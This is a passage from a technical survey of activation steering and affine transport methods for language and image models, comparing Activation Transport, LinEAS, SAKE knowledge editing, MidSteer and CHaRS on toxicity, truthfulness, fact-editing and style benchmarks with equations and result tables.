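The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we describe those two clouds by their positions along the diagonals, the correlations disappear, and Linear-AcT multiplies one coordinate by 1/3 and the other by 3. This is exactly the Gaussian map. A network's own coordinates may not remove the correlations in this way. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores dependence between activations and leave joint distributions to future work.

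Separate maps need very little memory and computation, however. The scales and shifts for 52 normalisation layers of Gemma2-2B take up 0.9 MB, and storing the observed ranges doubles this. If the strength is fixed, users can merge the map into a preceding linear layer, so steering adds no computation. This works only without the range restriction, because a linear layer cannot apply different maps to values inside and outside a range.

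### Reducing toxicity

Rodríguez and colleagues prompted Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B with 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to produce toxic text. They scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier and a language model judge, and measured their perplexity with Mistral-7B. For each method, the table shows the layer type and strength that most reduced toxicity, as measured by the classifier, while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 1.

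| Model and method | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (judge) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of continuations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no steering | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, AURA | 2.12% | 9.04% | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0% |
| Gemma2-2B, ITI-C | 0.74% | 5.36% | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6% |
| Gemma2-2B, Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6% |
| Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3% |
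| Llama3-8B, no steering | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3% |
| Llama3-8B, AURA | 1.90% | 8.12% | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5% |
| Llama3-8B, ITI-C | 1.60% | 6.53% | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7% |
| Llama3-8B, Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7% |
| Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5% |

As measured by the classifier, both versions of AcT removed more toxicity than the earlier methods, and they differed from each other by less than one toxic continuation per 1,000. The judge's ratings mostly matched the classifier's, but on Llama3-8B they showed slightly more toxicity with Linear-AcT than with ITI-C, and the least with Mean-AcT. On Gemma, Linear-AcT also raised perplexity more than Mean-AcT did and lowered MMLU accuracy slightly more. One small advantage of scaling was that Linear-AcT's continuations for Gemma were less repetitive than Mean-AcT's, and almost as varied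 as the unsteered model's.

AcT depended less than ITI-C on the choice of layer. On Gemma, ITI-C worked well on attention layers, but it left toxicity at 3.08% on normalisation layers and raised it to 4.50% on MLP layers. With either version of AcT, toxicity was at most 1.30% on all three layer types. Both versions did worse on Llama's MLP layers, where full strength was not the best setting. At strengths of 0.8 to 0.9, toxicity was still above 2%, and MMLU accuracy fell by 3.4 points with Linear-AcT and 4.6 with Mean-AcT.

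### Truthful answers and chosen topics

On TruthfulQA, the researchers measured MC1 accuracy, the share of questions for which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability.

| Method | Gemma2-2B, MC1 | Gemma2-2B, MMLU | Llama3-8B, MC1 | Llama3-8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 21.1% | 53.1% | 25.5% | 65.4% |
| ITI-C | 24.5% | 51.4% | 30.1% | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 25.1% | 51.8% | 32.9% | 64.8% |
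| Linear-AcT | 26.0% | 51.5% | 33.2% | 64.8% |

Scaling added 0.9 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Llama, or about eight and three of the 817 questions. The choice of layers mattered more. Linear-AcT's accuracy on Gemma was 22.5% when it steered only the normalisation layers that follow the attention and MLP blocks, instead of all normalisation layers. Scaling could also lower accuracy, as on Llama's MLP layers, where MMLU accuracy fell to 61.0% with Linear-AcT, compared with 65.0% with Mean-AcT.

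The two versions differed more when the task was to make Gemma2-2B write about a topic. For each of seven topics, such as football or clouds, the researchers used 700 sentences about the topic as the target and 700 other sentences as the source. The model then wrote 500 texts at each strength. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the judge found the topic in 87% of the texts. Mean-AcT worked best at about 2.5, and ITI-C needed a strength of about 5 to do as well as Linear-AcT.

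For example, the unsteered model continued "Once upon a time" with a story about an old man collecting mushrooms in a forest. When Linear-AcT steered it toward football at strength 0.5, the model wrote about a woman who plays soccer on Saturdays. At strength 1, it wrote about the history of televised football.

Linear-AcT's advantage here is that users don't have to search for a good strength. The comparison does not show that it can produce a stronger effect than a well-tuned shift. The comparison also raises a problem for the transport interpretation, because at a strength of 2.5, Mean-AcT moves the source far past the target mean. If matching the target produced the topic, a shift should work best at a strength close to 1. Results also vary between models, since AcT had a much weaker effect on Llama-3.2-3B in the similar test by Dixon and colleagues.

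### Image styles and unwanted objects

The same maps can steer text-to-image generators, and Rodríguez and colleagues tested them on SDXL-Lightning and FLUX.1 Schnell. To learn a style such as watercolour or anime, they used 2,048 image captions as source prompts and added descriptions of the style to make the target prompts. Each source prompt therefore had a matching target prompt, but the method ignores this pairing because it sorts the values of each coordinate separately.

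They then steered images for 512 new captions. On SDXL, Linear-AcT at full strength (1) raised the share of images that a classifier recognised as having the desired style from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their original similarity to the caption. Linear-AcT worked best at strength 1 on both SDXL and FLUX, whereas ITI-C worked best at 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX. In the published examples, ITI-C often distorted objects, and Mean-AcT sometimes failed to produce art nouveau or impressionism. Linear-AcT had only a weak effect on FLUX for some sketches and watercolours.

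Image generators also tend to draw objects that users ask them to leave out. For instance, a request for a plate of food without a pink elephant may produce one. The researchers fitted maps for pink elephants, white bears and gorillas, from prompts that mention the object to the same prompts without it. Both versions of AcT removed the objects better than ITI-C and kept more of the rest of the picture. Mean-AcT also removed the object in most of the published examples, so a shift may be enough for this task.

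### Training all layers together

AcT fits each map without considering its effect on later layers, so a good match at one layer can create a mismatch further on. *LinEAS* (2025) addresses this problem by training the maps for all layers together. It uses the same kind of map, with one scale ω and one shift b per coordinate, and minimises

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{m} W_2\big(\hat\alpha_{\ell m},\,\beta_{\ell m}\big)^2 ,$$

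where α̂ and β are the distributions of steered source values and target values for coordinate m at layer ℓ. Each term is easy to compute by sorting both lists and adding up the squared differences. The method runs source texts through the steered model, calculates this loss and uses gradient descent to adjust the scales and shifts. The model's own weights stay fixed. Because an early map affects every later layer, its gradient includes the mismatches it causes there.

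The sum over coordinates at one layer is never larger than the squared transport distance between the full clouds, and it can be zero even if the clouds' correlations differ. LinEAS may still respond to differing correlations if later layers turn them into differences in individual coordinates. AcT fits its maps separately, so it cannot correct the earlier map in that case.

LinEAS can also select which activations to change. One optional penalty is proportional to the sum of |ω − 1| and |b| over all coordinates, and sets many scales ω to exactly 1 and many shifts b to exactly 0. Another penalises the total change within each layer, which favours leaving whole layers unchanged. On Qwen-7B, with 32 source and 32 target sentences, LinEAS could steer only about 1% of the activations without losing its effect on toxicity. Perplexity and MMLU accuracy were slightly better than when steering all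 activations.

### LinEAS compared with Activation Transport

The researchers fitted both methods to either 32 or 1,024 sentences per class. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses to TET, a set of prompts designed to provoke toxicity.

| Model | No steering | Linear-AcT, 32 | LinEAS, 32 | Linear-AcT, 1,024 | LinEAS, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
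| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

LinEAS was clearly better on Gemma. The methods were close on the other three models, though Linear-AcT had slightly lower toxicity on all three with 1,024 sentences. Both usually reduced MMLU accuracy by about one point or less.

These figures use the best type of layer for each method. LinEAS had a larger advantage when both methods steered normalisation layers. In that setting, with 32 sentences, Linear-AcT raised toxicity on DeepSeek-7B from 18.6% to 24.3%, while LinEAS lowered it to 12.1%. Training the layers together therefore seems to help most by making the choice of layers less important.

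In the same experiments, CAA was fitted to 32 sentences and applied at all layers of Gemma2-2B. It reduced toxicity on TET to 2.4%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 53.0% to 26.9%, close to chance. Mean-AcT also adds mean differences at many layers, yet it did little damage in the earlier toxicity test, so the lack of scaling can't explain the harm from CAA. More likely reasons are the choice of layers and tokens, the smaller sample and the lack of a range restriction.

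LinEAS takes longer to fit than Linear-AcT or ITI-C. With 32 sentences, it needed 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT and 4 for ITI-C. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning took 5,940 seconds. It reduced toxicity on TET to 3.5% for Gemma2-2B, similar to LinEAS, and to 6.6% for Qwen-7B, far lower than LinEAS. However, its training reward came from the same toxicity classifier used to evaluate the results.

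Another experiment combined maps for two topics, such as fishing and elephants, by applying one after the other. *LinEAS* reports that both topics appeared in 19% of the texts with its sparse maps, compared with 1.3% for Linear-AcT and 17% when the researchers instead asked the model to include both. For single topics, Linear-AcT did better than LinEAS without sparsity penalties, at 82% versus 73%. Combining maps multiplies their scales, so two maps that each double a coordinate's spread together quadruple it. Sparse maps change fewer coordinates, so they are less likely to interfere with each other.

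Ten participants compared images steered by ITI-C, Linear-AcT and LinEAS, and chose the LinEAS version 63% of the time. An automatic measure of style was nearly the same for LinEAS (0.30) and Linear-AcT (0.29).

### Heads that push the wrong way

Both AcT and LinEAS assume that making source activations resemble target activations moves the output towards the target. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found that this assumption fails for some attention heads. These heads' activations clearly separate texts with a concept from texts without it, but shifting them towards the concept makes the model express it less. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one head detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding that head's mean-difference vector consistently reduced wealth-seeking.

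The researchers steered 529 combinations of head and concept in Gemma 3 12B, in each of which the head detected the concept well. Steering had a strong effect in the expected direction for 52 combinations and a similarly strong effect in the opposite direction for 42. Tan and colleagues found that a vector can work on most inputs and backfire on others, but steering these 42 backfired on average. One possible explanation is negative feedback, where a head responds to a concept by weakening it in later layers.

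Torop and colleagues identify these heads without generating any text. They steer one head by various amounts and measure whether the activations of later heads that detect the concept move towards or away from the concept. Using the average direction of this movement, they correctly classified 82% of 90 strongly acting heads as regular or inverted.

They used this test to improve ITI, which normally steers all the selected heads towards the concept. Reversing the direction for the heads identified as inverted gave better results in 27 of 30 experiments. In a test on refusals, reversing these heads also worked better than leaving them out.

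The same correction helped AcT. For heads identified as inverted, the researchers swapped the map meant to promote the concept with the one meant to suppress it. The table shows a judge's average rating, from 1 to 4, of how strongly the answers expressed the concept.

| Model and concept | Suppress, corrected | Suppress, AcT | No steering | Promote, AcT | Promote, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
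| Gemma 3 12B, refusal | 2.15 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 3.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, myopia | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.83 | 2.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B, corrigibility | 1.19 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 2.49 | 2.73 |

The correction improved all six results, even though Torop and colleagues had identified the inverted heads using vectors rather than affine maps. Before the correction, AcT had almost no effect on refusals, perhaps because the effects of regular and inverted heads cancelled out. A more accurate transport map would not solve this, because it would move the inverted heads' activations closer to the target and could strengthen their unwanted effect.

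The problem may be smaller where AcT usually intervenes. Torop and colleagues also steered the outputs of whole layers in Gemma 3 12B. Of 91 layer-concept combinations, nine had a strong effect in the expected direction and none in the opposite direction. They did not test the normalisation layers that Rodríguez and colleagues often used, or maps trained with LinEAS. LinEAS might partly compensate for inverted heads, because its loss rises when a head pushes later activations away from the target. But the loss also rewards moving that head's own activations towards the target.

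## Full affine maps in knowledge editing and diffusion models

A full matrix can correct correlations between coordinates, which the maps in Activation Transport and LinEAS cannot do. Since 2025, researchers have used full matrices to edit facts in language models and to steer text and image diffusion models. The strongest evidence that matching covariances helps comes from fact editing, where edits carried over to paraphrases far more often with the Gaussian map than with a mean-difference shift.

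### Editing a fact with SAKE

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer about one fact. After an edit that names a new US president, the model should also give the new name when asked for the head of state and change its answer about the president's son. Its answers about other countries should stay the same. Methods such as ROME change the model's weights to produce the new answer to a single prompt, and the edited model often fails on rephrased questions. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a Gaussian map to many prompts about the same fact.

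A language model such as GPT-4 writes 100 paraphrases of the original prompt, each worded so that the answer comes next. For tests on implications, the researchers added 10 to 50 prompts such as "The son of the US president is". The source set contains the last layer's vector at the last token of each prompt. For the target set, they put an instruction before each prompt, telling the model not to mention the old answer and to repeat a sentence that contains the new one. With this instruction, the unedited model is about to give the new answer when the prompt ends, and its vector at that point is used as a target example.

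SAKE has far fewer prompts than the vectors have dimensions (1,600 in GPT2-XL and 4,096 in Llama 2-7b), so it uses a form of shrinkage, adding a multiple of the identity matrix to both covariances (0.01 for GPT2-XL and 0.5 for Llama). In any direction where neither set of vectors varies, the two variances are then equal and the map only shifts. The map can do more than shift in at most about 300 directions, so SAKE is in effect a mean-difference shift with a covariance correction in a small part of the space.

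At run time, SAKE measures the distance from the new prompt's embedding to the centre of the fact's training prompts, and maps the last token's vector only if this distance is below a threshold. Raising the threshold applies the edit to more paraphrases but also to more unrelated questions. Each fact has its own map, so users can undo an edit by deleting the map. However, storage could become a problem, because full matrices for 2,000 facts in GPT2-XL would contain 5.1 billion numbers, more than three times the model's parameter count.

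The main test used 2,000 edits from the Counterfact dataset. The table gives the share of prompts with the right result, which is the new answer for the edited prompt and its paraphrases, and an unchanged answer for similar questions about other subjects. ActAdd adds the difference in activations between one pair of prompts and uses the same trigger as SAKE.

| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Other subjects |
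|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 99.55% | 73.70% | 82.67% |
| GPT2-XL, ActAdd | 85.00% | 29.78% | 82.75% |
| GPT2-XL, mean-difference shift | 85.05% | 35.45% | – |
| GPT2-XL, SAKE | 97.00% | 84.85% | 84.52% |
| Llama 2-7b, ROME | 99.95% | 68.20% | 93.48% |
| Llama 2-7b, ActAdd | 90.10% | 33.65% | 81.45% |
| Llama 2-7b, mean-difference shift | 91.05% | 40.73% | – |
| Llama 2-7b, SAKE | 97.70% | 82.03% | 85.59% |

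The shift and SAKE used the same prompts and the same trigger, so the gap of more than 40 points on paraphrases comes from the matrix. The last column depends mainly on the trigger, which is why the researchers left it out for the shift.

As with the Bios classifiers, the spread probably matters because the output depends on a cut-off. The model ranks the new answer above the old one only when the new answer's score, a linear function of the last layer's vector, is higher. Suppose the new score minus the old one has mean −3 and standard deviation 4 over the source prompts, and mean 3 and standard deviation 1 over the target prompts. If this difference is normally distributed, shifting only the mean still leaves the old answer ahead on about 23% of prompts. The Gaussian map also reduces the standard deviation to 1, which lowers the share to about 0.1%.

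Doubling the strength of the shift would also help, bringing the share in this example to about 1%. Scialanga and colleagues defined their shift only at strength 1, so some of SAKE's advantage may come from comparing it with an untuned baseline.

They also tested the implications of 885 edits to well-known facts, using two-step questions, such as one about the president's son, and indirect questions. The indirect questions describe the subject without naming it, for instance by calling Prince the founder of Paisley Park Records.

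| Model and method | Two-step questions | Indirect questions | Other names for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 38.62% | 16.67% | 51.96% |
| GPT2-XL, mean-difference shift | 47.85% | 32.14% | 52.74% |
| GPT2-XL, SAKE | 50.00% | 33.33% | 54.59% |
| Llama 2-7b, ROME | 27.51% | 8.28% | 47.72% |
| Llama 2-7b, mean-difference shift | 20.79% | 20.62% | 50.23% |
| Llama 2-7b, SAKE | 44.32% | 27.63% | 53.34% |

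For GPT2-XL, the shift did nearly as well as SAKE, so matching covariances added little. For Llama, SAKE scored more than twice as high as the shift on two-step questions. The experiments used about 50 implications per fact for Llama but only 10, plus randomly perturbed copies, for GPT2-XL. Matching covariances may help more when they are estimated from more varied prompts, although the models and the amount of regularisation also differed.

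Keeping other facts about the same subject unchanged was harder. SAKE preserved the model's answers to 58% of questions about these facts for GPT2-XL and 57% for Llama, compared with 39% and 30% for ROME. ActAdd did slightly better than SAKE on Llama, at 59%.

In another test, the prompt included a firm claim that the new answer was wrong. The edit held in 92% to 99% of cases with SAKE and in 1% to 33% with ROME. It held in 81% to 98% with ActAdd, which has no covariance correction, so most of this robustness seems to come from editing the last vector directly.

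### Masked diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models, such as LLaDA and Dream, start with a fully masked output and fill it in over a series of denoising steps rather than from left to right. At each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position, and a sampling rule makes some of these predictions permanent, usually the most confident ones. The other positions stay masked until a later step.

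In a masked diffusion model, each position can use the text on both sides, so there is no last token that summarises everything before it. *TimpaTeks* (Diandaru, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages LLaDA's activations over all tokens in a text, and then over all texts, before computing a difference of means. *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering in Masked Diffusion Models* (Lek, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also pools activations, but fits an affine map that matches the mean and covariance of the target pool.

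Their framework includes simpler methods as special cases. A mean shift uses the identity matrix, and directional removal uses I − ssᵀ, which deletes each vector's component along a unit vector s. Directional removal is the optimal map only if removing the source's variation along s gives the target's covariance. Real target activations also vary along s, so directional removal usually fails to match their covariance.

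Lek and colleagues report that affine transport improved instruction-following accuracy on LLaDA-Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream-Instruct by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points, with no extra computation at run time. These gains include the effect of moving the mean, so they do not measure the covariance's contribution separately.

Pooling can also distort a covariance. The covariance of activations pooled across denoising steps is the average covariance within steps plus the covariance of the steps' means. Suppose a coordinate rises as the output fills up, averaging −3 in the early half of the steps and 3 in the late half, in both source and target. Within each half, its variance is 1 in the source and 4 in the target, so the correct map doubles each point's distance from that half's mean. Pooling adds 9 to both variances, making them 10 and 13. The fitted map then stretches by a factor of only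 1.14 and moves the early mean from −3 to −3.42, although it should stay at −3. A mean-difference shift would leave both halves' means in place.

Fitting separate maps for early and late steps would avoid this but leave fewer examples for each. Timing probably matters, because earlier work cited in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) found that steering has the most effect in early steps. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) divides denoising into blocks of steps to study how sentiment, topic and style emerge.

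Aigueperse and colleagues also compared a mean shift with Activation Transport's coordinate-by-coordinate maps for making Dream-7B's text more negative. A classifier's average score for negative sentiment rose from 0.30 without steering to 0.44 with the shift and 0.42 with transport. They ran each method at one untuned strength, so the small difference is weak evidence of which is better.

Changing the sampling rule had a larger effect. When the rule weighted the model's confidence and each token's contribution to negative sentiment equally, the score reached 0.71 without any steering, and perplexity rose only from 7.0 to 8.0. In these models, the choice of which predictions to keep can matter more than the choice between a shift and a transport map.

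### Switching concepts with MidSteer

SAKE needs a trigger because its map suits only the source. *MidSteer* instead applies one affine map to every input, as LEACE does, and tries to replace a source concept with a target concept while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Let Z₁ be 1 for inputs with the source concept and 0 for all others, and define Z₂ in the same way for the target concept. Theorem 4.4 solves

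$$\min_{A,b}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|AX+b-X\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{Cov}(AX+b,Z_1)=\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z_2).$$

Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of all the data, and write c₁ = Cov(X, Z₁) and c₂ = Cov(X, Z₂). If Σ has an inverse, the solution for one pair of concepts is

$$r(x)=x+\frac{c_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c_1}\,(c_2-c_1).$$

Under the constraint, A sends c₁ to c₂, so A − I sends c₁ to c₂ − c₁. In whitened coordinates, the smallest matrix that does this sends every direction perpendicular to the whitened c₁ to zero. Every input therefore moves along c₂ − c₁, by an amount that depends on a linear score for the source concept.

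The covariance between X and a concept's indicator equals the concept's share of the data times the difference between the concept's mean and μ. When both concepts are equally common, the constraint requires the map to send the source mean to the target mean. MidSteer is then mean-difference steering with a strength that varies by input, from 1 at the source mean to 0 at μ. If the target is half as common as the source, the source mean moves only to the midpoint between μ and the target mean.

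This constraint is much weaker than that of SAKE or of Lek and colleagues. In 4,096 dimensions, it imposes 4,096 conditions on the matrix, whereas matching the target's covariance imposes about 8.4 million. MidSteer ignores how each concept's own examples are spread but uses the covariance of all the data, which the researchers estimated from 50,000 samples. They used 1,000 samples for each concept.

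If no input has the target concept, c₂ is zero and the formula becomes LEACE. If every input has exactly one of the two concepts, c₂ = −c₁ and the map moves each point twice as far as LEACE does. This swaps the source and target concepts, and the paper calls it LEACE-Switch.

The method fails when c₁ is zero, because the formula then divides by zero. This happens whenever the source mean equals the overall mean, as in the earlier example of two clouds with opposite correlations. The Gaussian map can handle that case. Even a small c₁ is a problem, since the average squared movement is ‖c₂ − c₁‖²/(c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁). With several pairs of concepts, the source covariances must also be linearly independent.

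To see how one-way switching works in two dimensions, suppose μ is zero, Σ is the identity, and horses and motorcycles are equally common, with means (2, 0) and (0, 2).

| Map applied to every input | Horse mean goes to | Motorcycle mean goes to | Overall mean goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference shift | (0, 2) | (−2, 4) | (−2, 2) |
| Swap of the two concepts | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
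| MidSteer | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

MidSteer leaves the motorcycle mean in place here because that mean's score for "horse" is zero. The constraint does not guarantee this in general, and related concepts may have overlapping scores. In this example, the map sends every point (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₁ + x₂), so it permanently discards one direction.

The image experiments used SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, to compare MidSteer with LEACE-Switch and with a plain reflection, which reverses each vector's component along the mean-difference direction without centring or whitening. The table shows results for switching horses to motorcycles. The motorcycle score measures how well an image matches the word "motorcycle". FID applies the Gaussian transport cost to image features, and here it measures how much steering changed the images.

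| Method | Motorcycle score, horse prompts | Motorcycle score, motorcycle prompts | FID, motorcycle prompts | FID, cow prompts | FID, dog prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – | – |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 | 28.6 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 | 20.8 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 | 20.7 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer left requests for motorcycles almost unchanged, because its constraint is one-way. The reflection and LEACE-Switch differ in centring and whitening, so comparing them shows the value of second moments. LEACE-Switch changed pictures of cows and dogs less than the reflection did, though it changed pictures of legislators slightly more (an FID of 28.2 versus 24.6).

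For text, the researchers tried to switch Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness. At strength 5, MidSteer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.346 for LEACE-Switch and 0.380 for the reflection, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. The reflection reduced a judge's score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10, while LEACE-Switch and MidSteer left it almost unchanged. This again suggests that accounting for the overall covariance limits side effects.

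Switching violence to peace in SDXL gave a less clear result. At strength 5, MidSteer reduced the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, while the reflection reduced it to 20.8. But the reflection had a slightly higher peace score (96.5 versus 94.0) and changed the images less (an FID of 122.2 versus 134.6). MidSteer at strength 3 had a lower violence score (12.5) and a lower FID (101.5) than the reflection at strength 5, but also a lower peace score (90.5). These main comparisons did not include the Gaussian map, so they don't show whether matching each concept's covariance would have improved the switch.

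## Moving clusters onto clusters, and a controlled comparison with the mean difference

A single affine map applies the same rule to every representation. If insults, threats and slurs lie in different regions of the space, each region may need its own displacement. Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering (CHaRS), which Abdullaev and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, divides the source and target into clusters and uses optimal transport to match them. But in October 2026, Makarov showed that CHaRS with its default settings reduces toxicity almost exactly as a mean-difference shift does. A variant with more clusters did better, although it is unclear whether transport is the reason.

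### Transport between mixtures

A Gaussian mixture is a distribution made up of several Gaussians, called components, each with its own mean, covariance and share of the mass. The optimal transport map between two mixtures has no general formula, and the intermediate distributions are usually not mixtures. In the earlier example, the source is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has half its mass at −1 and half at +1. The optimal map sends negative points to −1 and positive points to +1. Halfway through the move, no mass lies between −½ and ½, so the distribution cannot be a Gaussian mixture.

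Delon and Desolneux (2019), in *A Wasserstein-type distance in the space of Gaussian Mixture Models*, avoid this problem by allowing only transport plans that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. Each piece of such a plan starts in one source component and ends in one target component, and the cheapest way to make that move is the Gaussian map. The only remaining choice is how much mass w_kl to send from source component k to target component l. The lowest cost is therefore

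$$MW_2(\alpha,\beta)^2=\min_{w}\sum_{k,l}w_{kl}\,W_2(\alpha_k,\beta_l)^2 ,$$

where the row sums of w are the source components' shares and the column sums are the target components' shares. The size of this problem depends on the number of components and not on the dimension. With four components on each side, the table has 16 entries, and some optimal plan uses at most seven of them, even in 4,096 dimensions.

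The restriction can raise the cost. In the bell-curve example, the source is a single component, so the plan has to send half of it to −1 and half to +1 without regard to where each point lies. The squared cost is 2, compared with 0.40 for unrestricted transport. Delon and Desolneux prove that MW₂ exceeds W₂ by at most

$$\sqrt{2V_\alpha}+\sqrt{2V_\beta},$$

where V_α and V_β are the average total variances within the source and target components. The restriction therefore costs little when the clusters are tight. In the earlier example of insults at 0 and threats at 10, the clusters have no spread, so the two distances are equal.

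### How CHaRS simplifies the map

A mixture plan may send one point to several places, but steering needs a single destination. Averaging over the possible destinations of x gives

$$T(x)=\sum_{k,l}P(k\mid x)\,\frac{w_{kl}}{p_k}\,T_{kl}(x).$$

Here P(k | x) is the probability that x came from source component k, p_k is that component's share of the source, and T_kl is the Gaussian map from component k to target component l. Using this formula would require a covariance matrix for every cluster, and a few thousand examples are too few to estimate them in a language model's dimensions. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore use a simpler procedure:

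1. Divide the source and target representations into K clusters each with k-means, which places every point in the cluster with the nearest centre. Let a_i and b_j be the source and target cluster means, and p_i and q_j the clusters' shares.
2. Find an entropic plan P between the clusters, using the squared distance between their means as the cost. Sinkhorn's algorithm does this quickly because P has only K² entries.
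3. Give each source cluster the displacement from its mean to the average of its destinations:

$$D_i=\frac1{p_i}\sum_jP_{ij}\,b_j-a_i .$$

4. Move a new representation x by a weighted average of these displacements, multiplied by the steering strength λ:

$$x\;\mapsto\;x+\lambda\sum_i w_i(x)\,D_i,\qquad w_i(x)\propto p_i\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-a_i\|^2}{\sigma\,h(x)}\Big).$$

In the released code, h(x) is the median squared distance from x to the source cluster means. The bandwidth σ controls how heavily the method weights clusters near x. With a single cluster, the method is a mean-difference shift.

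The procedure assumes that paired clusters have equal covariances, which turns each Gaussian map T_kl into a shift. It therefore corrects differences in mean between paired clusters, but not differences in spread or correlation within them. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried a separate diagonal covariance for each cluster, but this made the method less effective, possibly because they had too few samples.

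The kernel weights replace the probabilities P(k | x), which would also require covariances. The weights are easier to compute and change smoothly with x, but they depend only on the distances from x to the cluster means. A representation can be equally far from two means and still be much more likely to belong to the cluster with the wider spread.

A variant called CHaRS-PCT keeps only the main directions in which the shifts between pairs of clusters differ. With K clusters, there are at most 2K − 2 such directions, so four clusters give at most six.

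### Published results

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, fitting both methods one layer after another.

| Model and method | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (judge) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no steering | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
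| Gemma2-2B, CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B, no steering | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| Llama3-8B, CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on all three models, although the difference on Gemma was within the variation between runs. It also raised perplexity on Wikipedia two to four and a half times as much. The two methods weren't compared at equal perplexity, so some of CHaRS's advantage may come from steering harder. The table also doesn't include a mean-difference method. Rodríguez and colleagues had found that Mean-AcT, which adds a mean difference at every layer, reduced toxicity about as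 well as Linear-AcT.

Abdullaev and colleagues also steered the image model FLUX.1 Dev towards cyberpunk and sketch styles, using maps fitted to 512 captions. CHaRS produced the cyberpunk style most reliably at strength 0.8, with little loss of similarity to the caption. Linear-AcT needed higher strengths, and its images then matched their captions less well.

In a study, 44 participants compared pairs of images and favoured CHaRS in 54% of choices for the cyberpunk style and 79% for the sketch style. For faithfulness to the caption, they favoured it in 60% and 63% of choices, respectively. In one published example, however, the caption described a man in front of horses, and steering replaced the horses with cars.

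In tests on refusals, CHaRS usually had a somewhat larger effect than a single mean-difference vector, but pairing each source cluster with its nearest target cluster worked almost as well as optimal transport.

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, later compared CHaRS with the mean-difference shift on six behaviours from the multiple-choice questions used for Contrastive Activation Addition. They tuned the methods on 50 questions per behaviour and tested them on another 50, with a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour. On Gemma-2-9B, the average probability of the wanted answer was 84.4% with CHaRS and 80.5% with the shift. Corrigibility accounts for the whole difference, at 96.0% with CHaRS and 71.0% with the shift. Over the other five behaviours, the shift averaged slightly higher, at 82.4% versus 82.0%. On Mistral-7B, the six-behaviour averages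 were 65.8% for CHaRS and 66.3% for the shift.

The same paper's new method reached 83.9% on Gemma and 81.3% on Mistral. It scores a representation by its average kernel similarity to the target examples minus its average similarity to the source examples, then moves the representation in the direction that increases this score fastest. Steering that depends on the input can therefore clearly outperform a fixed shift on some models. But this method has no transport plan and does not try to match the target distribution.

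### The average displacement is the mean difference

Makarov proved that the choice of plan has no effect on the average displacement of the clusters, if larger clusters count for more in proportion to their size. Multiplying the definition of D_i by p_i and summing over the source clusters gives

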